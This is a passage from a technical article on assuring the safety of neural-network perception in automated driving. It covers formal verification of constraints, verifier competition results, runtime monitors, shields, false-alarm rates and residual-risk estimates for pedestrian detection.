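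Context-based constraints add another difficulty. If the road's position comes from a map, the verifier may pair any image with any map and return a counterexample in which the image shows a motorway and the map shows a footpath. To verify a rule about successive images, the verifier would need a description of which images can follow one another.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues note in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that without a precondition restricting the pixel values, a verifier always returns counterexamples far from anything a camera would record, such as images without texture, and that experts reject these. The paper proposes learning the precondition from examples.

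Their test case was an Audi network that reads camera images and calculates the next waypoint and direction for a car. One desired property was that it should never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. People can recognise a right-hand bend in an image but cannot express it in pixels, so the researchers proceeded in three steps:

1. They trained a small classifier, the input characterizer, on labelled images. It reads the neuron values in a layer near the network's output and reports whether the road bends to the right.
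2. They recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron in that layer over the training images. Where these ranges were too loose, they also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons.
3. They asked a verifier whether any neuron values within these limits could make the characterizer report a right-hand bend while the network steered far to the left.

The verifier only has to analyse the layers after the chosen one, so it can ignore the millions of pixels and most of the network. The method proved the property, subject to conditions. It could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight ahead in a right-hand bend, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that the fault lies in the network itself. For other conditions, such as traffic in a neighbouring lane, the characterizer did little better than chance. Layers near the output tend to lose information that isn't necessary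 for the network's output.

The proof assumes that neuron values stay within the recorded limits when the network is used on the road. The training images came from one section of the German A9 motorway, so a tunnel or a mountain road might well produce values outside those limits. Cheng and colleagues therefore require a monitor that warns when this happens.

The proof also assumes that the characterizer is always right. If the characterizer overlooks a right-hand bend, the proof does not cover that image. Cheng and colleagues use γ for the probability of such a miss and claim a guarantee with probability 1 − γ. But γ is calculated over all images, including those without a bend. Suppose that 10 percent of images show a right-hand bend and the characterizer overlooks 5 percent of those. Then γ is 0.10 · 0.05, or 0.5 percent, and the guarantee is 99.5 percent, but the proof does not cover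 5 percent of the images that show a right-hand bend. Developers should therefore report the share of relevant images that the characterizer misses.

### Proofs about generated images

Developers can also state the precondition using a generative model, a network that produces images. They attach it to the front of the network under test, so that the combined network takes a few numbers describing a scene, turns them into an image, and processes the image. A condition on the scene can then be written as a simple range of those numbers.

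Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of this kind for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The generator receives the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 representing changes in the surroundings. The task is to prove that the steering command stays within a margin of a simple linear formula, which engineers can use to analyse the aircraft's movement. Nine verifiers solved all 60 cases, and the property held in 59 of them.

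Another benchmark in the competition resembles the 3-metre constraint. Its generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. For each small range of requested distances, the estimate must stay within a slightly wider range. The two best verifiers proved 8 of the 21 properties, found violations of 12, and left one undecided. Developers could express the 3-metre constraint directly by replacing the second network with their own detector and the vehicle with a pedestrian.

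Such a proof covers only images that the generator can produce. The two numbers for the taxiway's surroundings can hardly represent every combination of rain, shadow, dirt and worn paint. Similarly, the proof doesn't cover people with umbrellas if the generator never produces images of them.

The generator can also draw the wrong scene. Suppose it receives a distance of 20 metres but draws the pedestrian as she would appear at 25. A detector that reports 20 metres would satisfy the constraint in the proof, but it would underestimate the distance by 5 metres on a real image in which the pedestrian appears the same size. In the vehicle benchmark, the network that estimates the distance was trained together with the generator, so both may have learned the same error. Developers would have to compare generated images with real ones taken at measured distances, and because this checks only a sample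 of images, it cannot prove that the generator is always accurate.

### Searching for violations

When a proof fails or takes too long, developers can still search for counterexamples, a method researchers call falsification. A random search tries many inputs. A gradient search starts from one input, calculates which small changes bring the output closer to a violation, makes them, and repeats. In the two-neuron network with the constraint y ≤ 0.9, a gradient search starting at x = 0.3 would find that y rises with x, increase x, and soon reach an input that violates the constraint.

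The competition results suggest that simple searches find most of the violations known to exist. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal program, runs a gradient search and then tries linear bounds without splitting. In the main part of the competition, it found 1,007 violations, compared with 1,182 for the winner. It completed far fewer proofs, 544 compared with the winner's 1,982. It also found none of the counterexamples in a benchmark whose designers had hidden them from gradient searches, while the winner found 45. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no violation exists.

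Invariants suit such searches because developers can test them on unlabelled inputs. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) presents Nomos, a language for writing rules that compare several runs of a model. Checking a k-safety property takes k runs, so a detector's invariance under a small shift is a 2-safety property.

A Nomos specification defines how to derive the inputs from one another, which conditions they must meet, how to run the model, and what must hold of the outputs. For example, one specification is for a model that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. Each test copies a person from the data and adds 1 to 10 felonies to the copy. The specification requires the copy to have no more than 20 felonies in total and its predicted risk to be no lower than the original's. Nomos turns the specification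 into a test program that draws people at random and records every pair that breaks the rule.

Some properties need many more runs, such as a 20-safety property for a moon-landing game. The same controller plays ten rounds over the original surface and ten over a lower one, which gives it more time to land. Each pair of rounds uses the same random numbers, and the controller must land successfully at least as often over the lower surface.

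Christakis and colleagues tested 52 combinations of property and model, on data ranging from credit records to speech, and found violations in 33. They required a classifier of handwritten digits to classify a sharp image correctly whenever it classified a blurred version of that image correctly. They found about 22 cases in which it classified only the blurred version correctly.

A similar rule could require the pedestrian detector to find everyone in the clear image whom it finds when artificial fog is added. Another could require the reported distance to increase when the same figure is moved from 15 to 20 metres in an otherwise identical scene. A violation shows that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but not necessarily which one, and an unrealistic edit may have caused it. A detector that understates both distances by the same amount still satisfies the second rule.

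Verifiers can sometimes prove rules over several runs by treating two copies of the network as one larger network. This doubles the number of neurons, so the worst case rises from 2ⁿ combinations to 2²ⁿ. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's new specification format can express such rules. In a benchmark that tested the ACAS Xu networks for monotonicity, four verifiers found violations for all 50 questions.

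### When a proof is wrong

Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. A proof that an output never exceeds 0.3 could be correct for exact numbers but false for the program running in a car. The order of additions also affects rounding, so the same network can give slightly different results on two processors.

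The verifier also rounds its calculations. Reluplex used double-precision numbers because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee them. Developers can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter constraint, such as a limit of 2.99 metres instead of 3. They should also verify the version of the network that will run in the car, since compressing a network for a smaller chip can change its outputs by much more than a rounding error.

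Rounding also makes it hard to judge counterexamples near a limit. In the two-neuron network, y ≤ 1 holds for every x from −1 to 1. If the judges tolerate inputs slightly outside this range, x = 1.0001 becomes a counterexample, and a verifier that proves the constraint and one that refutes it both appear to be right. Earlier competitions allowed such a tolerance, but since 2026 a counterexample's input has to meet the precondition exactly. If its output breaks the constraint only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the verifier still earns its points, but the result does not count against another verifier's proof.

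Verifiers can also contain programming errors. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one. In the main part, six of the programs had the following results:

| Verifier | Proofs | Violations found | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
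| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The last column also includes reported violations without a valid counterexample, so not every entry is a false proof. A program called Agate had 955 incorrect results, and its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that prepared them.

False proofs can go undetected because nobody knows the right answer to most questions, and the judges can reject a proof only if another program produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a verifier called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while no other program proved more than 123. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks but none on this one. The benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all questions with known counterexamples beforehand, and they warn that it may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT's result could be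 a real advance or an error.

Benchmarks with known answers are a better test. One contains 50 logical formulas that have a solution and 50 that do not, each written as a network. The α,β-CROWN team designed another, which contains hidden counterexamples, and their own program received its only penalty on it.

Vibecheck, the runner-up, had no incorrect results among its 3,108 answers, although its developers created it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. This is encouraging, but a safety case that relies on a verifier also needs evidence that the verifier is reliable. Developers can run two verifiers that share no code, or insert a known violation and check that the verifier finds it. A more thorough solution, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require every verifier to output its full proof. A much simpler program could then check each step, just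 as a single run of the network can already check a counterexample.

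## Checking constraints in operation and acting on violations

Proofs about camera images cover only tiny sets of inputs, so developers also need a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks each output while the vehicle is on the road. The monitor can find an output that breaks a constraint and trigger a response while there is still time, but it can't show that the detector is right.

### What a monitor needs

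A monitor can only check quantities that it can measure in the car. For the 3-metre constraint, it could use a radar measurement in place of the true distance, but any radar error could then cause a false alarm. The monitor also has to check preconditions. An input that fails the precondition cannot break the constraint, but Salay and Czarnecki still treat the failure as an error, because there is no reason to trust the output outside the conditions the developers specified.

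The monitor has very little time. In the braking example, the car needs 19 metres to stop and the controller brakes at 22. At 50 km/h, the car covers this 3-metre margin in 0.22 seconds, and the margin has to allow for both the detector's error and any delay the monitor adds. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) measures a similar margin in camera frames. In its example, the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. At 30 frames a second, a monitor that reacted only when the tracker lost the car would leave a sixth of a second to respond.

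A monitor also needs some independence from the network. If both use the same camera, low sun can blind both at once. A second sensor helps, but it has its own blind spots. In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021), checks against the car's own sensor found only about 90 percent of the position errors in a simulated intersection, because other objects hid some road users from that sensor.

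Finally, developers have to decide in advance what the car will do when an alarm sounds. The car's response depends on how they connect the monitor, the network and the brake.

### Four architectures

Salay and Czarnecki describe several ways to build a safe system around an unreliable ML component. Four of them use constraints or a stricter programmed requirement.

The simplest design is a monitor with a fail-safe state. The monitor checks each output of the pedestrian detector against the partial specification. If an output violates it, the monitor switches the function off and brings the car to a safe state, such as a controlled stop. Developers build the monitor to a high ASIL.

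In a gated architecture, an ordinary program first applies the constraints, here the height limit and the body description. It passes an object to the network only if neither constraint determines the output. Developers could train the network on those cases alone. This design assumes that the partial specification is always right where it applies.

In the Simplex architecture, which comes from control engineering, a simpler, more cautious program takes over when the network's confidence is low. In Salay and Czarnecki's example, the network detects a pedestrian with low confidence, and the fallback program treats the object as a pedestrian if it is less than 8 feet tall. The car then allows for sudden movements in any direction. Being under 8 feet tall is necessary but not sufficient for being a pedestrian, so the fallback also counts dustbins and postboxes as people. This would be impractical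 for every object on the street but may be tolerable for the few that the network classifies with low confidence. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to faults in obstacle detection and aims to make collision avoidance verifiable.

The fourth design is the safety envelope, which here means an architecture, whereas Rueß and Burton use the term for a set of safe states. A programmed component runs alongside the network, enforces a stricter rule such as "brake for objects", and has sole responsibility for safety. The network can only improve the driving within those limits, for instance by slowing early for someone who seems about to cross. Salay and Czarnecki state that the goal of this design is an error rate of zero, but radar's trouble with Coke cans is a reason to doubt that this is realistic.

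### When the constraint itself is wrong

The street performer on stilts is ten feet tall, so the 8-foot rule does not hold for him. Suppose he stands in the road and the detector reports him as a pedestrian, but the pedestrian brake acts only on objects whose final classification is pedestrian.

| Architecture | Detector reports him with high confidence | Detector reports him with low confidence |
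|---|---|---|
| Monitor with fail-safe state | Alarm, and the car stops | Alarm, and the car stops |
| Gated | The rule excludes him, and the car does not brake | The rule excludes him, and the car does not brake |
| Simplex | The detection stands, and the car brakes | The rule excludes him, and the car does not brake |
| Safety envelope | The car brakes for an object | The car brakes for an object |

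The gated architecture does worst because the network never processes the image, so a better network would not help. This architecture is suitable only for hard constraints. The fail-safe monitor stops the car for the wrong reason, and would also stop it if the performer were standing harmlessly on the pavement. Simplex protects the performer only while the network is confident.

The safety envelope does well here because it doesn't use the height rule, but it depends on rules of its own. If its programmers set it to ignore anything less than 30 centimetres high, to avoid braking for litter, it would miss a person lying in the road. The network might detect that person, but this design doesn't use the network's output to make safety decisions.

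### Choosing a response

Stopping is only one possible response to a violation. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of response. A fail-safe response brings the car to a state of minimal risk, a fail-operational response switches to a backup, and a fail-degraded response continues more cautiously, for example by driving slower and keeping a larger gap to the car ahead. Developers can also have the system simply record the violation or warn the driver.

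| Response | If the alarm is right | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Log the case | Engineers can study it later, but the car does not react | Engineers lose a little time |
| Warn the driver | Helps if the driver is attentive and has time to act | The driver learns to ignore warnings |
| Slow down | The car needs less room to stop | The journey takes slightly longer |
| Replace the output | Removes the error if the replacement is better | The system loses a correct output |
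| Stop | Can prevent a collision ahead | The car behind may not stop in time |

Slowing down often offers the best balance. With the braking values used earlier, slowing from 50 to 40 km/h shortens the stopping distance from 19.0 to 13.3 metres. Salay and Czarnecki recommend logging doubtful cases so that developers can improve the training data, although this does not protect the person in front of the car.

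*Dual Stress* (2026) reports replaying 85 simulated collisions with full braking from the moment the monitor raised its alarm. The vehicle avoided 82 of them. The researchers had not yet tested equally hard braking at moments without an alarm. The result shows that the alarms came early enough for braking to prevent most of these collisions, but some of the benefit may come from braking at almost any time before the crash.

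When a pedestrian detection violates a constraint, the riskiest response is to discard it. If the constraint check raised a false alarm, this removes a real person from the detector's output, and the rest of the system has no information that anyone was there. The other responses leave the detection in place.

Discarding detections is also likely to remove the same person many times in a row. If a map puts the kerb in the wrong place, a rule about distance from the road will reject a pedestrian in every frame. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) suggests that this matters, because in its simulations of a car following another vehicle, the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall share of frames with a detection. A car can cope with scattered missed detections, but a monitor that discards someone for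 a full second creates a long gap where there was none. Developers who want fewer needless emergency stops can keep the doubtful detection and make the car slow down until another sensor confirms or refutes it.

### Counting false alarms

False alarms add up quickly because the monitor runs on every frame. Suppose a camera takes 30 frames a second and the monitor wrongly raises an alarm on one frame in 1,000:

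30 · 3,600 = 108,000 frames an hour

108,000 / 1,000 = 108 false alarms an hour

The monitor raises a false alarm about every 33 seconds. If the detector makes one dangerous error every ten hours, there will be 1,080 false alarms for each one. To limit false alarms to one in 100 hours, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one frame in 11 million.

A common remedy is to respond only after several violations in a row. If false alarms in different frames were independent, five in a row would have a probability of 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵, and would happen about once in a million years of driving. But frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so whatever caused one false alarm will probably cause another. Suppose that after a false alarm, the next frame also has one with a probability of 0.9. The 108 false alarms then come in runs that average ten frames:

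108 / 10 = 10.8 runs an hour

10.8 · 0.9⁴ ≈ 7.1 runs an hour that last at least five frames

Waiting therefore removes only about a third of the separate incidents. It also takes 0.17 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 metres. The braking example allows 3 metres, so 0.7 metres remain for the detector's errors.

How strongly errors are correlated across frames depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021) contrasts two reasons why a system may misplace an oncoming car. Errors caused by rain or snow can be treated as independent from one event to the next, but a car surface that reflects badly affects every event. Waiting may therefore help a monitor ignore errors from raindrops, but it will not remove a false alarm caused by the car's surface.

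In *LSRE* (2025), a filter over time reduced the share of frames with a false alarm from 8.29 to 0.98 percent during 30 minutes of normal driving in the CARLA simulator. The paper describes this as stable enough for practical use in a car. At 30 frames a second, however, 0.98 percent would still be over 1,000 frames an hour. Whether a driver could tolerate that depends on how many separate incidents those frames form and what the car does in each.

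Monitors that look for sudden changes also have trouble with persistent errors, because an object that is consistently in the wrong place appears steady. The plausibility checks in *Fault-Tolerant Perception* detected more than 95 percent of brief position errors above 0.4 metres in one test, but they became less reliable as errors lasted over more frames.

Developers can also limit the probability of a false alarm over a whole drive instead of per frame. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a learned function that is supposed to show that a controller stays within safe states. The monitor accumulates evidence against the function step by step and raises an alarm when there is enough. If the function is valid, the probability of any alarm during an episode, such as a drive, stays below a chosen value, such as 1 percent,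 however many steps the monitor checks. Developers can relate this probability to the driver's experience, but the monitor may need several steps to gather its evidence.

### A monitor in simulated fog and glare

Yang and Wang tested a monitor for YOLOv4, an image network from 2020, on pedestrian detection in CARLA. Their framework, FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), turns rules in temporal logic into a monitoring program. The rule they tested was that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead must have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames. The monitor used less than 0.1 percent as much processor time as the detector, and under 1 megabyte of memory.

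The tests covered 100 ordinary scenarios with clear visibility and 100 difficult ones, which varied the rain, the fog and the angle of the sun, and partly hid pedestrians behind street furniture. The detector failed without any sign of trouble in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor raised an alarm in 29 of these, or 93.5 percent. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs.

In one of the 29, the car turned toward a low sun and the detector missed a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor had already recorded her, so it raised an alarm when she disappeared from the detections without leaving the area. In another, a mailbox hid up to 40 percent of a man on the pavement, and his detection score dropped from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. If a rule requires a high score in 90 percent of frames, three low frames violate it only when the monitor's time window is shorter than 30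 frames, so the choice of window can determine whether such a brief drop counts as a failure.

In the two runs that the monitor missed, the detector classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence, and no rule covered this error. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that forbids the detector from classifying a real pedestrian as a statue. A monitor can check that rule in a simulator, where each object's true class is available, but not in a car on the road. In traffic, a monitor could instead check that nothing classified as a statue changes its position. This would catch a misclassified pedestrian who is walking, but not one who is standing still.

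The sample is too small to estimate either rate precisely. With 29 detections in 31 failures, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 79 to 99 percent. Yang and Wang calculate that the true false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6 percent of runs, which would mean about two false alarms an hour if each run lasted a minute. They credit the absence of false alarms in their tests to tuning the thresholds on ordinary and difficult cases, so driving that differs from those cases could well produce some.

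A bigger limitation is how Yang and Wang defined failure. A run failed if the detector's output broke the same rule that the monitor checks, so a working monitor should catch nearly all failures by design. The 93.5 percent is therefore weak evidence of how well the monitor catches other dangerous errors. A detector that confidently reports a pedestrian at twice her true distance satisfies the rule, and so does one that never reports her, because the rule applies only to objects already classified as pedestrians. Yang and Wang acknowledge that they tested one simulator, one family of rules and one type of model, and that the monitor is only as good as its specifications.

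### Missed objects in real recordings

Finding objects that a detector has never reported is much harder. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tried this with a lidar-based detector on the nuScenes recordings. Their monitor is a small network that takes as input summary statistics of the detector's internal activations over four frames, half a second apart. It should raise an alarm if the detector has missed a road user in a strip 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car, or has misplaced one by more than 3 metres.

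When set to catch 95 percent of the frames with such an error, the monitor also raised an alarm on 75.9 percent of the frames without one. A version that used single frames did so on 81.8 percent. The test set contained 918 frames with errors and 5,101 without, so the better monitor would raise about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones. An alarm therefore raises the chance that a frame contains an error only from 15 to 18 percent, which hardly justifies braking. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an additional signal that needs little computation and do not claim that it could assure safety by itself.

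They also tested the detector's own confidence as a warning sign, and it did worse than chance. A missed object may have no score, and frames with errors tend to contain more objects, including some that the detector finds easily and scores highly. The Simplex architecture switches to its cautious rule only when confidence is low, so it does not switch if the detector overlooks a child beside three clearly visible adults.

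### How developers test monitors

Most monitors have had little testing outside the laboratory. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry publications on monitoring ML systems in all fields. Of these, 52.9 percent tested their proposals in laboratory experiments, simulations or similar settings, and 23.5 percent proposed a solution without evaluating it. Only 13.2 percent (18 publications) evaluated monitoring in industry or with practitioners. Fifty-six publications listed no limitations.

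According to the review's tables, seven publications monitored safety with explicit rules and 13 with learned models, including one that used both. Constraints of the kind Salay and Czarnecki proposed are therefore a small part of monitoring practice. Several publications left engineers to set alarm thresholds by hand, and only one listed preventing alert fatigue as a goal. The review excluded publications that gave only technical details of drift tests, so it does not cover everything a car maker might use. Even so, its findings suggest that developers should expect to run their own road trials before relying on a published false-alarm rate.

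### Shields

Some monitors have their response built in. A shield checks each command from a neural controller and replaces it if it seems unsafe. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, present a method called Aegis that generates very short shields. One of them, for a quadcopter with tilt angle η and angular velocity ω, first calculates a safe command:

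κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω

If the network's command differs from the safe command κ by more than 0.59, the shield sends κ instead. For example, with η = 0.2 and ω = 0.1, κ is −0.225. The shield passes a network command of 0.3, which differs from κ by 0.525, but replaces a command of 0.5, which differs by 0.725.

To find the formula for κ, Aegis calculates the starting states from which the simple controller would always stay safe, looks for permitted starting states outside that set, and adjusts the formula until none are left. It then chooses the threshold by running the system many times, looking for a value that prevents violations with as few unnecessary interventions as possible.

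Shi and colleagues compared Aegis with an earlier method on eight simulated control systems, including pendulums, a line of cars and a car that must stay near the centre of its lane. The earlier method's shields predict the next state and test it with a long polynomial. The table gives averages over the eight systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each.

| | No shield | Earlier shield | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
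| Safety violations per 1,000 runs | 79 | 0 | 0 |
| Replaced commands per 1,000 runs | None | 473 | 313 |
| Added computing time | None | 2.76 s | 1.28 s |
| Added memory | None | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB |

With Aegis's shields, the systems took longer to settle into a steady state, averaging 23.6 steps compared with 13.3 for the networks alone.

The proof guarantees safety only for the simple controller running by itself, and it assumes that Aegis has inferred the system's dynamics correctly. In operation, the network may still choose any command within 0.59 of the safe one, and the only evidence that this margin is small enough comes from test runs. If a system completes 1,000 runs without a violation, we can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 0.3 percent of such runs would contain one.

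A similar shield could limit a car's acceleration according to the distance of the nearest pedestrian, much as the interval does in Brosowsky's vehicle-following controller. But these shields do not check their input, which is two to seven numbers describing the state of the world. In the car, the distance would come from the pedestrian detector. If the detector missed someone, the shield would treat the road as empty and let the car accelerate.

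## Judging whether a set of constraints is sufficient

Monitors and shields miss some dangerous errors, so a safety case has to argue that the errors left over are rare enough. Constraints enter this argument as an assumption-guarantee contract:

for every input i: if A(i), then G(i, M(i))

M(i) is the output of the whole ML system, including any program that checks or corrects the network. A stands for the assumptions about the operating domain and the rest of the car, and G for the guarantees about the output. For the emergency brake, A might include a speed of at most 50 km/h, a road that allows braking at 8 m/s², and a working camera. G would include the rule that the detector overstates a pedestrian's distance by at most 3 metres. The contract guarantees nothing on ice, so the safety case also needs an argument that the car will recognise ice and slow down.

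Developers can deduce part of the argument, since the braking calculation shows that the car stops in time if the detector keeps to the 3 metres. No comparable calculation shows that the detector does so on every image. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, holds that developers have to infer this from evidence, and replaces the contract with a requirement on probability:

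Pr[G holds, given that A holds] ≥ acceptance criterion

Burton distinguishes four kinds of evidence. Developers can measure the failure rate on representative tests, and they can study the network's weaknesses, such as whether its errors occur one at a time or in runs. They can also measure how many errors the safeguards catch in operation. If the safety argument is still too weak, they can change the design, for instance with better training data or a narrower operating domain, and measure again. Burton calls inferring performance on the road from these measurements a "leap of faith", which developers should keep as small as possible.

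### From missed frames to crashes

A detector's miss rate does not by itself reveal how often the car will crash. *The missing link* proposes a way to connect the two. Developers list hazardous misperception patterns, each of which combines a driving situation with the sequences of errors that could cause a crash in it. For each pattern they multiply three probabilities:

Pr[situation] · Pr[error sequence, given the situation] · Pr[crash, given both]

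They add up the results and include a further term for patterns that nobody has listed.

In the paper's example, a car travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car, which a lidar network should detect ten times a second. A dangerous delay in braking takes at least 14 missed detections. The approach lasts at most 55 frames. On the KITTI recordings, the network missed the car ahead in 5.2 percent of 1,479 ordinary frames and in 4.5 percent of 67 frames from crowded scenes. To allow for sampling error, the researchers calculated with upper limits of 6.7 and 11.0 percent. If the misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 in 55 frames is

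ordinary scenes: 1.15 · 10⁻⁵

crowded scenes: 2.06 · 10⁻³

weighted by frequency: 0.973 · 1.15 · 10⁻⁵ + 0.043 · 2.06 · 10⁻³ ≈ 1.0 · 10⁻⁴

The two weights add up to slightly more than one because they are also upper limits. The resulting bound is one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. The paper assumes an intersection every 500 metres with a stopped car at each, so the bound corresponds to one crash in about 5,000 km. That would be unacceptable as an actual crash rate, but the calculation is deliberately conservative and counts every dangerous sequence as a crash. Crowded scenes contribute 89 percent of the bound, although the network missed slightly fewer cars in them. Their upper limit is high because the sample was small, so testing more crowded scenes might lower the bound without any change to the network.

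Assuming that misses in different frames are independent leads to an underestimate of the risk. The paper acknowledges that the network may miss an unusual car in every frame. In the extreme case, a 6.7 percent miss rate could mean that the network never detects 6.7 percent of cars and always detects the rest. The probability of a dangerous sequence in ordinary scenes would then be 1 in 15 instead of 1 in 87,000.

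### Five questions for a reviewer

The reviewer should check that each constraint traces to a hazard. The 3-metre constraint does, because a larger error can make the car brake too late. The rule that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once does not trace to any hazard of this brake, so obeying it adds nothing to this safety case. The reviewer should also check that each hazard, including needless braking, has a constraint.

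Developers can check whether each constraint is true in the operating domain. For example, a rule about distance from the road has no clear meaning on a shared street without kerbs. Developers can look for exceptions by applying the constraints to correctly labelled recordings. If 3,000 independent pedestrians all satisfy a rule, developers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 people break it in comparable traffic (3/n, where n is the number of pedestrians).

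Judging whether a set of constraints is sufficient involves looking for hazardous errors that satisfy all of them. Suppose a monitor checks that a pedestrian's reported distance is between 0 and 80 metres, their calculated height is between 1.0 and 2.44 metres, and their speed is no more than 15 m/s. A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) approaches a girl 1.10 metres tall who is standing in the road, and the detector reports her at twice her true distance in every image. Her calculated height is 2.20 metres, which passes. The reported distance shrinks twice as fast as the true one, so she seems to be running towards the car at 13.9 m/s, which also passes. The controller brakes when the reported distance is 22 metres, but she is 11 metres away and the car needs 19 metres to stop.

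A speed limit of 13 m/s would catch this error at 50 km/h but not at 45 km/h. Developers can search for more cases like it by feeding the monitor each type of error from the hazard analysis.

For each constraint, the reviewer should compare its wording with what the evidence that it is met covers. If the constraint applies to all pedestrians by day and night, a daytime test supports it only for daytime.

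The safety case should name the people responsible for revising the constraints when the domain changes, and the events that require a review, such as a launch in another city or a new map supplier. Otherwise a constraint that was true at release may stay in the monitor long after it has become false.

### Calculating the residual risk

Suppose the detector makes a hazardous error in 1 of 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, and the monitor catches 93 percent of these errors. The share of encounters with an uncaught hazardous error is

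0.0001 · (1 − 0.93) = 0.000007

or 7 in a million. If 100,000 cars each have 1,000 encounters a year, this comes to 700 uncaught errors a year. Some will do no harm because the driver brakes. On the other hand, catching an error helps only if the car can still respond. If a tenth of the alarms come too late, another 9.3 in a million remain, for a total of 16.3.

The calculation holds only if the monitor catches the same share of errors in use as it did in tests. Suppose it catches every pedestrian that the detector reports and then loses, but none that the detector never reports. If lost pedestrians make up 93 percent of the errors in tests, the catch rate is 93 percent. The rate falls to 50 percent if they make up only half of the errors in traffic, and 50 encounters in a million then have an uncaught error, even though the monitor and the detector's overall error rate are unchanged.

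Burton therefore requires a separate diagnostic coverage, the share of errors that are caught, for each class of error. For a pedestrian detector, he suggests plausibility checks for false detections and comparison with other sensors for some missed detections. He lists no safeguard during operation for incorrect classifications, so developers have to make these rare enough through training and design.

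Small samples add further uncertainty. The true catch rate of FAME, the monitor tested in simulated fog and glare, could be anywhere from 79 to 99 percent. At a hazardous error rate of 1 in 10,000 encounters, a million encounters would produce about 100 errors, of which FAME would miss between 1 and 21. Because errors would be so rare, estimating the catch rate more precisely on real roads would take a great deal of driving.

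### Separate estimates for each situation

In *CUBICS* (August 2026), Herd, Kelly and Trapp proposed a method for keeping such numbers current by updating them from cars in use. The network can run in shadow mode, in which it processes real traffic but does not control the car. Developers first divide the operating domain by features such as rain, wind and time of day. Three features with two values each give eight situations, and the program keeps a separate record for each.

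From r successes and s failures in a situation, it calculates

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

estimated success rate = belief + a · uncertainty

The number a is the success rate that developers assume before they have any data, here 0.5. If the detector has found 5 people and missed 17, the belief is 5/24, or 0.208, and the uncertainty is 2/24, or 0.083. The estimate is 0.208 + 0.5 · 0.083, or 0.25. If the estimated probability of rain is 80 percent, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. The program also calculates an overall estimate, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

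In a simulation with 5,000 trials and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true values in all eight situations but remained more uncertain in the rare ones. Herd and colleagues then applied the method to the object detector YOLOv12 using the BDD100K validation images.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
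| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The figure for all images hides the poor result in fog. The paper nevertheless lists fog at dawn or dusk among the situations where detection seems adequate but needs more testing. This seems too mild, since under the paper's own model the 95 percent interval for the detection rate runs from about 10 to 44 percent, well below the rate in clear daylight. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the 22 people could come from only a few images.

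These tests used a fixed collection of labelled images and a simulation, not data from cars in use. Shadow mode provides no labels, so another sensor or a human reviewer would have to determine whether the detector missed someone. The situation was also known in both tests, so neither tested splitting observations between situations. In a separate check, the researchers deliberately assigned some clear-day results to fog, which made the detector look better in fog than it was.

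Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that their method never gives old data less weight. Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of people in its first 10,000 encounters and 10 percent in the next 1,000, after a change in traffic. The method would estimate a miss rate of only about 1.8 percent. The number of situations can also become unmanageable, since ten features with three values each give 59,049, most of which would have hardly any data. The method counts a missed person far away as much as one directly ahead. It also has no estimate for a situation nobody has defined, such as smoke from a wildfire.

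### Standards in late 2026

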